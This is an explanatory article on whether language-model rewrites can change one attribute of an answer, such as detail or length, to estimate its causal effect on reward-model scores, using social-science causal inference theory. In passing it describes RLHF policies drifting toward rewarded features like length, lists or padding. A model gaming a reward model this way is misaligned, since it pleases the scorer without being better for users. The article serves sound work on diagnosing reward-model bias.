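# Can language model rewrites isolate a single attribute for causal reward learning?

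## What it would mean to change one attribute of an answer

A reward model scores answers to prompts, and developers use its scores as a substitute for human preference when they train or evaluate a language model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model under training (the policy) writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward model gives extra points for length, bulleted lists or a confident tone, the policy will drift towards answers with those features, whether or not they are better.

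To find or fix such a fault, researchers have to separate the attributes that affect a reward model's score from those that merely accompany them. An attribute is any property of an answer that can be named and varied, such as length, detail, tone or correctness. A common way to separate them is to have a language model rewrite an answer so that one attribute changes. This method depends on the rewrite changing only that attribute.

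### How preference pairs teach a reward model

Take an invented case. A user asks how long to wait before cutting a fresh loaf of bread, and gets this answer:

> Let the loaf cool for an hour before you cut it. The inside is still setting, and a hot loaf tears.

A language model told to make the answer "more detailed" might return:

The loaf should cool on a wire rack for one to two hours before you cut it. While it is hot, the gelatinised starch in the crumb hasn't firmed and steam is still escaping, so cutting it usually leaves a gummy texture and can make the loaf go stale faster.

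Show both to a person, record which one they choose, and the result is a preference pair. Developers collect many thousands of these. They then take a language model and attach a small layer that outputs a single number, the score, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, turns two scores into a probability that answer A beats answer B:

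P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores. Suppose the reward model gives the detailed answer 1.2 and the short one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the formula gives the detailed answer a 69% chance of being preferred. Only the difference matters, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same probability.

Training then adjusts the model to reduce a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. If the person chose the detailed answer, the loss is 0.37 and the correction to the score difference is mild. If they chose the short one, the loss is 1.17 and the correction is more than twice as strong, in the opposite direction.

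The label records which answer won but not why, so any feature that helps predict the winner lowers the loss. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) counted such features in 2,500 examples from Skywork, a preference dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one of the two answers was formatted as a list, the list won 65.5% of the time. Jargon beat plain wording 54.4% of the time. A reward model that could see only whether an answer was a list would minimize its loss on those mixed pairs by scoring lists 0.64 higher. Its average loss would fall from 0.693, the value for giving both answers equal odds, to 0.644. That reduction is small, but training will still favor it. The cues "genuinely predict the chosen response" in the training data, as *Patterning in Practice* (2026) puts it, so relying on them is not a mistake by the standard of the loss.

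Length is the best-known case. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 answers that people had rated from 1 to 100, after stating how much qualities such as factuality and creativity mattered to them. Length and formatting, which were not in the survey, were associated with the ratings at least as strongly as text measures used as proxies for the surveyed qualities. In preference datasets, the chosen answer is more often the longer one, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which reinforcement learning greatly amplified a slight imbalance of this kind.

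People may well prefer longer answers because they often contain more, rather than because they like length itself. An attribute is spurious when it is correlated with preferred answers in the data but doesn't make them better, and the preference pairs alone often can't show whether length is spurious. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that complete answers usually need elaboration, so answers that are both complete and succinct are rare. With few such answers in the data, it is hard for a reward model to learn whether people preferred an answer for its completeness or its length.

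They also measured how such overlap between attributes affects a reward model's accuracy. They built training sets in which the true reward was one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and varied the correlation between the two. With a correlation of 0.6, close to the 0.63 in the full dataset they drew on, the trained reward model picked the right answer in 67.8% of new pairs with the same correlation. On pairs where the correlation was negative, accuracy fell to 59.7%. Not all of that 8.1-point drop comes from the training correlation, since there was already a gap of 4.8 points when the two attributes were uncorrelated in training. But the gap grew steadily as the training correlation rose, reaching 9.8 points at 0.9.

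Developers have to measure length bias in each reward model, because assuming a bias towards length and subtracting it is risky with the current generation. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models and found a significant length bias in every one, but not always in the same direction. An older model favoured verbose answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to remove that preference, penalised verbosity so much that they sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one.

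### Why comparing averages fails

The obvious measurement is to collect answers, label each as detailed or not, score them all, and compare the averages:

naive estimate = mean score of answers with the attribute − mean score of answers without it

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) explain in *RATE* that if the negative reviews in a dataset also tend to have more typos and sloppier formatting, comparing them with positive reviews measures typos and formatting along with sentiment.

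Suppose a reward model gives no credit for detail and deducts two points from any answer with typos. If 10 of 100 detailed answers contain typos, that group loses 0.2 points on average. If 60 of 100 brief answers contain typos, that group loses 1.2. The naive estimate of detail's effect is then one point, although the true effect is zero. Collecting a million answers at the same typo rates would not help, because the estimate would get closer to one point, not zero.

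Comparing only answers with equally many typos would control for typos, but not for tone, vocabulary, accuracy or whatever else differs between people (or models) who write at length and those who don't, and nobody has a complete list of those differences. The problem also arises in practice. On several leading reward models, Reber and colleagues found that the naive method gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than their own corrected method, which has a language model rewrite each answer twice.

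### The version of the answer that nobody wrote

What the naive estimate misses is a comparison of each answer with itself. Write W = 1 if an answer has the attribute and W = 0 if it lacks it. For a prompt X, let Y(1) be the answer with the attribute and Y(0) the same answer without it, alike in every other respect. Two such versions, meant to differ in the target attribute only, form a counterfactual pair. With R for the reward model's score and E for an average over prompts and answers, the average treatment effect is

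ATE = E( R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0)) )

The effect of an attribute is the mean change in score when the attribute is switched on and everything else stays fixed. In the typo example, the effect is zero, as it should be.

The effect need not be the same for every answer, so it is useful to split it by where the answers start:

ATT = E( R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0)) | W = 1 )

ATU = E( R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0)) | W = 0 )

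The average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) is the average reward that answers with the attribute would lose without it. The average treatment effect on the untreated (ATU) is the average reward that answers lacking the attribute would gain with it. Suppose brief answers would gain 1.5 points from more detail, while detailed answers would lose only 0.3 from trimming. If a quarter of the answers are detailed, the ATE, which averages over all answers, is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.2, which describes neither group well. Reber and colleagues see no reason to expect the three quantities to agree, and advise choosing the one that fits the question. The ATU is probably the right choice for someone worried that a policy will learn to pad its short answers.

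Computing any of these quantities requires both versions of each answer, but a dataset normally holds only one. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. In medicine it has no direct solution, because a patient either took the drug or did not, and nobody can observe the other outcome. The problem is easier with reward models, because a reward model can score any text, so only the other version of the answer is missing.

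That is the gap the rewrite is supposed to fill. Give a language model the brief answer, tell it to add detail and change nothing else, and treat the result as Y(1). Researchers who use the method don't pretend that the result is exact. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, call the ideal textual counterfactual intractable and describe their rewrites as approximations. Reber and colleagues define the error as the score of the rewrite minus the score of the true counterfactual:

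error = R(X, rewrite) − R(X, true counterfactual)

Nobody can compute this directly, since anyone who had the true counterfactual would not need the rewrite.

### What else changed in the bread answer

The rewritten bread answer does have more detail. It mentions a wire rack and gives a mechanism. Quite a lot else is different too:

- The answer grew from 21 words to 56, and its longest sentence from 11 words to 37.
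- The advice changed, from one hour to "one to two hours".
- One reason disappeared (a hot loaf tears) and two new ones took its place, either of which could be wrong.
- The vocabulary became technical: "gelatinised", "crumb".
- Flat statements gave way to hedged ones, with "usually" and "can".
- A compliment to the user appeared at the front.

If the reward model gives the original 0.4 and the rewrite 1.2, the difference of 0.8 is the combined effect of everything on this list plus the detail. The compliment might account for half of it. The hedges might have lowered the score and hidden part of the effect of detail.

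The example is invented, but it is a fair one. To illustrate length bias, Bharadwaj and colleagues print a ten-word sentence on the benefits of exercise next to a longer version. Their instruction for length rewrites was to "make it longer, but change *nothing* else", but the longer version also adds jogging and cycling, a figure of 30 minutes a day, a reference to cortisol, and the hedge "may experience".

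### Measuring a reward model and training one

Researchers use these pairs in two different ways. One is measurement, in which they score both versions of each answer and average the difference over many answers. Fein and colleagues, for instance, had a language model make correct solutions to school mathematics problems more verbose, which raised their average length from 171 words to 477. They then checked how often each reward model still ranked the correct solution above a wrong one.

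The other use of rewrites is to make training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues took preference pairs in which neither answer showed a given bias, had a language model add the bias to the rejected answer, and trained the reward model to score the unchanged chosen answer higher. Crome, a method by Srivastava and colleagues, also rewrites answers to make them better or worse on qualities such as factuality.

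In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a model to propose behaviours that might explain why one answer outscored another. They then test each proposal twice. A rewriter adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower it. Even after training, only 38% to 48% of proposals passed both tests, depending on the models involved. It is hard to tell whether a failed proposal was wrong or the rewriter changed something else that moved the score the other way. *RewardExplainer* then inserts behaviours that look unrelated to quality into rejected answers to make new training pairs.

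Off-target changes, the changes a rewrite makes beyond the one requested, distort the result when rewrites are used for measurement and affect what the reward model learns when they are used for training. If every artificially lengthened answer also opens with a compliment, a reward model trained to mark those answers down may learn to penalize compliments. The preference label can also become wrong, because a rejected answer that gained correct and useful facts while getting longer may now be the better one. To guard against this, He et al. discard pairs in which the chosen answer is no longer better.

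### Three requirements for isolation

For a rewrite to isolate an attribute, three things have to hold:

1. The target attribute changes.
2. Nothing else that affects the score changes.
3. The instruction names a definite attribute.

Checking that the target attribute changed is easy for length, which a program can count. For detail or tone, somebody has to judge whether it changed, and Reber and colleagues recommend reading samples and revising the instruction until the rewrites look right. They add that reading catches unintended changes much less reliably.

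A rewrite can isolate one attribute while changing others, as long as the others don't affect the score. If compliments don't affect a reward model's score, a rewrite that adds both detail and "Great question!" still measures the effect of detail on that model. The same rewrite might fail to isolate detail for another reward model. Unfortunately, knowing which changes are harmless requires already knowing what affects the score, which is what the measurement was supposed to find out. Training is more demanding still, because a reward model can learn to use cues that didn't affect its score before.

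The attribute being changed needs to be definite. Reber and colleagues compare the instruction to make an answer "more helpful" with a longer one that also asks for additional relevant information or clarification. These are different interventions and produce different rewrites, so an effect of "helpfulness" means little without the wording of the instruction. On similar grounds, He and colleagues object to broad, predefined attributes and ask for behaviours that are "atomic" and that a rewriter can add or remove locally. Published instructions don't always meet that standard. The one Bharadwaj and colleagues used for vagueness asks for two changes, a wider range of topics and less detail about each.

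"More detailed" has the same weakness. It could mean more reasons, more exact quantities or more steps, and a reward model might value these differently. Narrowing the instruction to "state the cooling time more exactly" comes closer to a single change, but we would learn much less about detail in general. Keeping the broad attribute and forbidding extra words does not work either, because the rewriter can then add facts only by cutting or compressing old ones. Some attributes are entangled, meaning that they tend to change together, by definition or through the writer's habits. Adding detail doesn't require adding a compliment, so a better rewriter would leave the compliment out. But more facts normally take more words to state, however good the rewriter is. Social scientists ran into the same difficulty when they began to treat texts as treatments in which the feature that has the effect,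 called a latent treatment, has to be inferred from the words.

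## Texts that carry many attributes at once: theory from the social sciences

Political scientists have faced this problem with human readers. Christian Fong and Justin Grimmer published an experiment in 2016 in which 1,886 voters each read up to four short biographies of American congressional candidates, drawn at random from 1,246 on Wikipedia, and rated each candidate from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Suppose we want to know whether voters warm to candidates with a military background. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Imai and Nakamura, 2026) reprints two of the biographies. One describes a lawyer who served for a time in the US Army. The other mentions no military service, but it is also nearly twice as long and covers the man's brothers, his apprenticeship as a printer, his marriage and his son.

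Readers were assigned texts at random, so differences between the readers can't explain a gap between the two men's ratings. The gap is the effect of reading one whole text instead of the other. It can't be attributed to army service alone, because the texts also differ in length, family history and everything else.

### From a text to an attribute

To study the effect of an attribute, researchers need a rule for deciding which texts have it. *How to make causal inferences using texts* (Egami et al., 2022) calls this rule the codebook function, g. It assigns each text a value, such as 1 if a biography mentions military service and 0 if it doesn't. The rule can be a word list, a trained classifier or the judgement of someone who reads every text. Many different texts get the same value, and researchers can change a text's value only by changing its words, which also carry other attributes.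 This is why political scientists call the attribute latent.

If the attribute is detail, g might return 1 when an answer contains at least five distinct facts, reasons or quantities. The short bread answer has three (an hour's wait, a crumb that is still setting, a loaf that tears), and the rewrite has about six.

Egami and colleagues point out that a concept can apply to two collections of texts even when the same codebook doesn't work for both. Right-wing populism might show up as affection for Donald Trump in American editorials and as distaste for the European Union in British ones. The same problem arises with detail, which is mostly times and quantities in a recipe but may be edge cases and version numbers in a programming answer. One codebook, or one instruction to a rewriter, may therefore not pick out the same thing in both. Egami and colleagues also want researchers to settle g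 before using it to estimate effects, because a rule learned from the same outcomes can build the result into the definition.

### What random assignment leaves open

In 2023 Fong and Grimmer, in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, worked out what else has to be true before an experiment with texts can give the effect of an attribute. Let W be the target attribute and B everything else in the text that affects the response. Let r(w, b) be the average response to texts with W = w and B = b. The average treatment effect is then

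ATE = Σ over b of ( r(1, b) − r(0, b) ) × P(B = b)

In words, compare texts that have the attribute with texts that lack it but are otherwise alike, then average over how common each kind of text is. Unfortunately researchers observe W and not B. What they can compute is the naive estimate, which equals the ATE if four assumptions hold:

1. A reader's response depends only on the text that this reader sees.
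2. Which text a reader gets is unrelated to how the reader would respond, and every text has some chance of reaching any reader.
3. W and B together determine the average response, and every value of B occurs both with and without the attribute (overlap).
4. Either W and B are independent across the texts, or B has no effect on the average response.

Random assignment delivers the second assumption. It does nothing for the fourth, which depends on how people write.

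Fong and Grimmer illustrate the failure with invented numbers for campaign advertisements. The target attribute is negativity, the outcome is voter turnout, and the unmeasured attribute is whether the advertisement focuses on policy.

| | Not about policy | About policy |
|---|---|---|
| Not negative | 40% turnout | 50% turnout |
| Negative | 35% turnout | 39% turnout |

Negativity lowers turnout by 5 points in one column and 11 in the other. Half of the advertisements are about policy, so the true average effect is a fall of 8 points. But only a quarter of the negative advertisements are about policy, compared with two thirds of the others. Average turnout is therefore 36% after negative advertisements and 46.7% after the others, a difference of 10.7 points. The extra 2.7 points come from the difference in policy focus, even though the experimenters assigned the advertisements at random.

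Both halves of the fourth assumption look doubtful when the attributes are detail and length instead of negativity and policy focus. Detailed answers tend to be long, and length often affects reward models' scores.

*How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2018), the preprint of the later article, made a stronger assumption, that g captures everything in the text that matters to the average response. In its example of how this could fail, two biographies both mention military service, but one adds a dishonourable discharge. Applied to a reward model, the 2018 assumption would mean that nothing except detail affects the score, which is plainly false. The later assumption lets other attributes matter as long as they don't vary with the target.

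Even the weaker assumption can't hold for every attribute someone could invent. Fong and Grimmer give the example of copying the target attribute's labels and then moving 20% of the texts in each group to the other. This creates a new "attribute" that correlates with the target and appears to affect the outcome, so it automatically violates the fourth assumption. The attribute "contains at least three numbers" has a similar relation to detail, and adjusting for it would remove much of what we wanted to measure. Fong and Grimmer advise worrying about attributes that are conceptually distinct from the target, common in the texts and plausibly related to the outcome, and length meets all three criteria.

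### Rewrites as mass-produced vignettes

To isolate one attribute of a text, social scientists usually run a vignette experiment. The researcher writes two short texts that are meant to differ only in that attribute and shows each reader one of them. These texts are much like a counterfactual pair, and a language model can produce thousands of such pairs by rewriting.

The vignette design has a weakness that Fong and Grimmer call aliasing, in which another attribute changes whenever the target does. They reviewed 51 articles that used texts as treatments, published in two leading political science journals between 2015 and 2019. Of the 29 survey experiments, 66% were open to aliasing. In one study, which may not be typical, the text with an ethnic appeal urged people to vote and the control text urged them to recycle. The texts therefore differed in the appeal and in whether they mentioned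 voting, the month of the election and the environment. Measuring these differences afterwards wouldn't separate their effects, because they always change together.

A second weakness is that 97% of those survey experiments used a single text per condition, so their results may not hold for texts that differ in length, complexity or other attributes. Rewriting does much better because it changes the attribute in thousands of answers that differ in other ways. This is close to what Fong and Grimmer recommend, which is to use many texts per treatment.

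Rewriting also removes some ordinary confounding, since typos that the rewriter doesn't fix appear in both versions. But rewrites still change attributes other than the target, and if those changes come with every rewrite, a larger sample won't separate their effects from the target's.

### Attributes that an editor can and can't pull apart

Whether a better rewriter could avoid this depends on the attributes. Imai and Nakamura call the required condition separability. The response must depend on the target attribute and a separate set of other attributes, and it must be possible to change the target without changing the others. Formally, the target can't be a deterministic function of the other attributes, and the others can't vary as a function of the target.

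The explanation uses two toy collections of sentences. In the first, the target attribute is a male pronoun and the other attribute is the word "lawyer" or "doctor". Two thirds of the sentences with either word have a male pronoun, compared with one third of the rest, so the attributes are correlated. They are still separable, because an editor can change "He is a lawyer" to "She is a lawyer" without changing the occupation.

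In the second collection, the target is the title "Mr." and the other attribute is again a male pronoun. An editor who changes "Mrs. Park loves her children" into a sentence about Mr. Park also has to change "her" to "his", so separability fails no matter how careful the editor is.

Detail and compliments can be varied separately, like the pronoun and the lawyer, while detail and length are harder to separate and so are closer to "Mr." and "his". The second comparison is imperfect because an editor can lengthen an answer with padding, without adding detail, and can then replace the padding with facts at the same length. But if an answer has no padding, it is hard to add facts without making it longer.

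For contrast, *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (Imai and Nakamura, 2026) estimates how much a night-time setting affects how violent protest photographs look to people. Night-time photographs look more violent partly because they more often show fire, smoke and police. But one could change a photograph from night to day without altering any of these, so separability is plausible. Adjusting for the images' other features reduced the estimated effect of night by more than half.

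Using a language model to edit text doesn't make two attributes separable. A model learns which words go together in ordinary text, so Imai and Nakamura warn that an instruction to change one concept may also change correlated concepts. They had Llama 3 write 4,000 biographies and gave each a made-up outcome, so that they knew the true effect. When the target attribute was military background and the confounders were a topic and the text's sentiment, their estimator had little bias. When they used two topics that shared words such as "college" and "elected", every estimator they tried, including their own, did badly.

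They also suggest having a person or a language model change only the target attribute, then checking whether the effect estimated on the altered texts matches the estimate from the originals. This requires a new set of ratings when the subjects are human, but a reward model only has to score more text. I would not rely too heavily on agreement between the two estimates, because a rewriter with the same habits as the original writers could reproduce the same bias.

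### Why controlling for more can make things worse

Instead of editing answers, researchers can take existing ones and adjust statistically for everything except the target attribute. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, distinguish two effects that such an analysis might estimate. The natural effect is the difference in outcomes between texts with and without the attribute as they occur, so it includes the effects of whatever tends to accompany the attribute. The isolated effect is the difference when the rest of the text has the same distribution in both groups.

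Estimating the isolated effect requires a description of the rest of the text, and any usable description leaves things out. Lin and colleagues use an outcome model to predict the response from the target attribute and this description. They also use the description to compute weights that give more influence to texts with unusual combinations of the attribute and the rest of the text. If p is the probability that a text has the attribute, given the description, a text with the attribute gets a weight of 1/p and a text without it gets −1/(1 − p).

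They define one measure for each part:

- Fidelity, σ², is the average squared error of the outcome model.
- Overlap, ν², is the average squared weight.

Smaller is better for both, and together they limit the bias that the omitted parts of the text can cause:

(estimate − true effect)² ≤ σ² × ν² × C_Y² × C_D²

The analyst chooses the last two terms, which express how much the omitted parts could add to the outcome model and to the weights.

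If we describe the rest of an answer only by its topic, overlap is good because detailed and plain answers occur on every topic, but the outcome model predicts scores poorly because it ignores length. Adding length improves the predictions but reduces overlap, since we now need detailed and plain answers of the same length, and hardly any 20-word answers are detailed. Let p be the probability that an answer is detailed, given its topic and length. When p is 0.5, the average squared weight is 1/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 4. When p is 0.01, it is 100 + 1.01, or about 101. With the other terms unchanged, the limit on the bias becomes five times as wide, unless the outcome model's typical error falls to a fifth.

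This trade-off doesn't always favour the shorter description. Lin and colleagues tested their method on Amazon reviews, with an artificial outcome built from ten categories of words. As they increased the number of categories in the description from two to nine, overlap got worse but the estimates moved closer to the known effect. In a second test, on Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, they compared their estimates with a clinical trial. Two estimates that used large embeddings (long lists of numbers that summarise a text) fell outside the trial's confidence interval, but both fell inside it after the researchers compressed each embedding to 200 numbers. All the estimates in the second test were very noisy, so the test is weak evidence either way.

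Estimates can be implausible when overlap fails badly. On the real candidate ratings, Imai and Nakamura found that two earlier methods gave all 5,291 observations an estimated treatment probability below 0.01 or above 0.99. The estimated effect of a military background on the 100-point scale was 45.7 points with one method and minus 4.3 with the other. Imai and Nakamura's own method, which is designed to discard information that predicts only the treatment, gave an estimate of 4.9 points.

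How hard it is to estimate the effect of detail at fixed length also depends on which answers we average over. For answers that are already detailed, we only need plain answers that match them, and long, plain answers are common enough. The average effect of adding detail to plain answers (the ATU) is harder to estimate because it also requires short, detailed answers.

### Holding the remainder fixed

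*Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (Wibisono and Wang, 2026) states more explicitly what has to stay the same. This is the remainder, which is every property of the text other than the target attribute. If the target is the formality of a university course description, the remainder includes its facts, length, directness, politeness and examples. Overlap then has to hold among texts with the same remainder.

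Their intervention resamples existing texts instead of editing them. Among texts that share a remainder, it draws those with more of the attribute more often. Suppose two equally common answers have the same content and length, but one has a detail score of 0.8 and a reward of 5, and the other has a detail score of 0.2 and a reward of 3. Turning detail "on" means drawing the first answer 80% of the time, for an average reward of 4.6. Turning it "off" means drawing it 20% of the time, for an average of 3.4, so the effect is 1.2. Because the comparison uses only existing texts, it doesn't require a score for an impossible one. However, the effect describes a shift in a population of answers, not what would happen to any particular answer after a rewrite.

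In practice, researchers have to use a rougher description of the rest of the text. If that description records content but not length, a policy that favours detailed answers will also favour long ones. Wibisono and Wang call this a "bundled policy". It still has a well-defined effect, which researchers can learn from the data under Wibisono and Wang's other assumptions, but that effect combines detail and length.

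They also show that a clean description is hard to build. They tested two published embeddings meant to capture style on simple reviews of food and drink, in which the item was the content and the adjective was the style. A classifier could still tell food from drink with 97% accuracy from one embedding and 96% from the other. Their main aim, though, is to discover which attribute has the largest effect by learning it from the outcomes, which risks leakage.

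### The many ways to add detail

Social scientists normally assume that a treatment has no hidden versions. This assumption holds when the treatment is an exact text, but many different texts can satisfy an instruction such as "more detailed".

Epidemiologists face this problem with treatments such as weight loss. Losing ten kilos through exercise probably doesn't have the same effect on health as losing them through heavy smoking, so "the effect of losing ten kilos" is ambiguous. Miguel Hernán and Tyler VanderWeele discuss such cases as compound treatments. The ambiguity would disappear if a person had the same outcome whichever version of the treatment they got, an assumption VanderWeele calls treatment variation irrelevance.

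For rewrites, the assumption would require every way of adding detail to change the score equally. Suppose instead that adding quantities raises a reward model's score by 2 points and adding reasons raises it by 1. A rewriter that adds quantities to 70% of answers and reasons to the other 30% would measure an average effect of detail of 1.7. A rewriter with the opposite proportions would measure 1.3. Both measurements are correct, but each is the effect of a different mixture of quantities and reasons.

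Researchers can always redefine the treatment as "detail, the way this rewriter adds it", but Fong and Grimmer note that such redefinitions make it much harder to connect an experiment to a theory. That may matter less to developers. If the policy adds detail in the same way as the rewriter, the effect of the whole mixture is a reasonable guide to how much reward the policy would gain, though a poor guide to how the reward model would score detail in another style.

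### Dividing a gap of three points

Now take the simplest version of the detail-and-length problem. A reward model scores detailed answers 3 points higher than plain ones, and the detailed answers are always longer by the same amount. Assume that the effects of detail and length add up:

score = baseline + d × detail + l × length

where detail and length are each 0 or 1. The data give one equation, d + l = 3. Detail could be worth 3 and length nothing, or detail 2 and length 1, or detail 1 and length 2. Detail could even be worth 5 and length minus 2, which is a realistic possibility given that Fein and colleagues found newer reward models that penalise verbosity. Every further pair gives the same equation, so no amount of data of this kind will settle the split.

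A different kind of text will separate the effect of length (l) from the effect of detail (d). Suppose we pad the plain answers to the length of the detailed ones without adding any detail, and the score rises by 1. Then l = 1 and d = 2.

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 1 (padded) |
| Detailed | 2, if the effects add up | 3 |

The long column alone is enough to show, without the additive assumption, that detail adds 2 to the reward at the longer length. We need the assumption for the short column, where the detailed answer is hard to write. If a reward model scores detail higher only when an answer has room to explain it, the true value in the short, detailed cell could be well below 2.

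The padding must also change only the length. If it makes the answer repetitive and the reward model deducts half a point for repetition, then the observed gain of 1 is a length effect of 1.5 minus a repetition penalty of 0.5. Detail is then worth 1.5, not 2.

Researchers have fitted additive models of this sort to real comparisons. In one study, which Imai and Nakamura reanalyse, 3,317 people made 13,268 comparisons between pairs of political arguments. The original model resembles the Bradley-Terry model, with a separate term for each of 14 rhetorical elements, such as an appeal to authority, and another for the argument's length. The reanalysis replaces the hand-picked terms with a flexible function of the whole text, but still adds this function to the effect of the rhetorical element. With only 336 distinct arguments, a model without this additive restriction would not have given reliable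 estimates.

### Total effect or effect at fixed length

In the example, 3 is the total effect of adding detail, including the effect of the extra words it needs, and 2 is the effect of adding detail at fixed length. Neither is the "real" effect of detail, and which one to use depends on whether the question allows length to change.

Fong and Grimmer discuss a similar choice about the tone of negative advertisements. They advise against adjusting for tone because they regard a negative tone as a consequence of attacking an opponent, and therefore as part of the treatment. By that reasoning, the words needed to state a fact count as part of the effect of detail, but padding and compliments that the rewriter routinely adds do not.

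A developer who wants to predict how much reward a policy will gain by writing more detailed answers needs the total effect of detail. To find out whether the reward rises because of the added information or just the extra words, the developer needs the effect of detail at fixed length. The effect of length also matters, because a policy can gain reward through padding alone.

The total effect also differs from the natural effect, as Lin and colleagues use the term. Suppose people who write detailed answers also make fewer typos, and this earns them another half point. The natural effect would be 3.5. The total effect excludes the half point because adding detail to an answer does not correct its typos.

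### What is easier with a reward model

Most of this theory assumes human readers. A voter who has read one version of a biography can't read the other as if for the first time. Voters also differ, so researchers need many of them to get a stable average. A single reward model replaces all these voters and scores each version independently, so the first two of Fong and Grimmer's assumptions hold more or less automatically, and researchers can calculate the exact score gap for any pair.

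Trying more versions is also easy. A researcher can score the plain answer, the padded answer, the detailed answer, and the plain answer with a compliment for each of thousands of prompts. Fong and Grimmer observe that texts have an advantage over other sources of confounding, because every possible confounder is in the text and anyone who thinks of one can measure it. This applies fully to a reward model, because its only inputs are the prompt and the answer.

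Even exact scores can't show how much of a gap comes from each of two attributes if both rise together in every pair. Small off-target changes may also affect the score even when a person would overlook them, so some researchers compare rewrites with plain paraphrases.

The missing cell in the table is also still a problem. A dataset of human ratings might contain no detailed 20-word answers. A reward model will score such an answer, but if it saw few like it in training, the score may reflect the odd, telegraphic style more than the detail.

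## Leakage between treatment, adjustment and outcome

To estimate how much of a reward gap comes from detail and how much from length, a researcher needs a definition of detail, a description of the rest of the answer, and a score. Leakage occurs when information about the treatment or the outcome enters a step that should not use it, such as when the scores influence the definition of detail. It is easy to overlook because the calculations still run and the results often look better than they should.

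### Definitions learned from the scores

Suppose a developer has 1,000 scored answers and wants to know what a reward model favours. The developer sorts the answers by score, notices that the top answers tend to contain numbers, and defines an answer as detailed if it contains at least three numbers. If the developer then uses the same 1,000 answers to estimate the effect of detail on score, the estimate will almost certainly be positive, because the developer chose the definition for its association with high scores.

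Egami and colleagues, whose codebook function g gives each text its value of the attribute, find two faults in this procedure. The more familiar one is overfitting, in which a pattern holds in the sample but not beyond it. If the developer runs independent tests of 20 definitions of detail at the 5% level, and none has a real effect, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Texts allow far more than 20 definitions of detail. Reading the texts to check the chosen definition is a weak safeguard, because people easily justify a pattern they have already seen.

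The other fault is that the effects being estimated can depend on who gets the treatment. Egami and colleagues imagine an experiment on four people, two of whom get a treatment before all four write a response. Persons 1 and 2 write about candidates' morals if treated and taxes if not. Persons 3 and 4 write about polarization if treated and immigration if not. The analyst makes one category for each topic that appears. If persons 1 and 2 are treated, the only categories are morals and immigration, but if persons 1 and 3 are treated, all four topics appear. The effect on writing about taxes therefore exists under only some assignments, so it makes no sense to ask whether the estimates would be right on average.

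The same thing can happen when the text is the treatment. In a different sample of 1,000 answers, the high scorers might have stood out for their reasons instead of their numbers. The short bread answer, which gives two reasons and hardly any numbers, might then have counted as detailed, even with the same wording and score. The analyst has made its treatment depend on how other answers scored, and causal inference normally assumes there is no such dependence.

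One study shows how much the definition can matter. Egami and colleagues studied which features of a complaint to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau lead to a timely response from the company, using an algorithm that learned the features from the complaints and their outcomes. They reported eight features in the 2018 preprint and five in the 2022 article, and labelled one in each list as detailed. Detailed complaints were more likely to get a prompt response in the preprint but less likely in the article. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the features rest on different keywords and the other features in each analysis also differ. But a reader who saw only the label would draw opposite conclusions about the effect of detail from the two versions.

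As a remedy, Egami and colleagues recommend splitting the sample. Researchers use one part of the data to develop g, revising it as often as they like, then freeze it and estimate the effect on the other part. In the complaints study, they used 10% of the data for discovery and 90% for estimation. The scores in the second part can't influence the definition of g, and a pattern that was only noise in the first part is unlikely to recur. Splitting doesn't make the definition unique, though, since researchers might have developed a different g from a different split.

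The researchers may use the second part only once. In a survey experiment on immigration, Egami and colleagues found after looking at the second part that some of their category labels were inaccurate. Correcting the labels then would have defeated the purpose of the split, so they reran the experiment with 1,094 new respondents.

Splitting the data matters just as much when a language model proposes the definition. *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text* (Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal, 2025) uses a language model to suggest themes that distinguish two groups of texts. A person then scores texts that the model hasn't seen, without knowing which group each came from. The held-out texts guard against overfitting, and the human scoring guards against theme labels that don't describe what actually differs between the groups.

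### Adjustments that reveal the treatment

Leakage can also enter through the description of the rest of the text, which researchers use to compare texts that are otherwise similar. Daoud, Jerzak and Johansson (2022) described this problem for treatments outside the text in *Conceptualizing Treatment Leakage in Text-based Causal Inference*, and called it treatment leakage. Suppose researchers study a drug and use medical records to adjust for how ill the patients were. If doctors wrote part of each record after prescribing the drug, the records also show who got it. Formally, treatment leakage means that the text still depends on the treatment among equally ill patients.

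Daoud and colleagues measured the damage from leakage by having GPT-2 write documents in which some paragraphs reflected the treatment and others reflected a confounder. The true effect of the treatment was 5.

| What the analysis used from the text | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −2.3 |
| Everything | −7.0 |
| Everything except the treatment paragraphs | 3.5 |
| Neither the treatment nor the confounder paragraphs | −2.9 |

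Adjusting for the whole text gave a worse estimate than ignoring it, because the text predicted the treatment almost perfectly, so hardly any treated documents had comparable untreated ones. When Daoud and colleagues removed the treatment paragraphs, a step they call text distillation, the confidence interval (1.2 to 5.8) included the true value. But they knew which paragraphs to remove because they had generated the documents.

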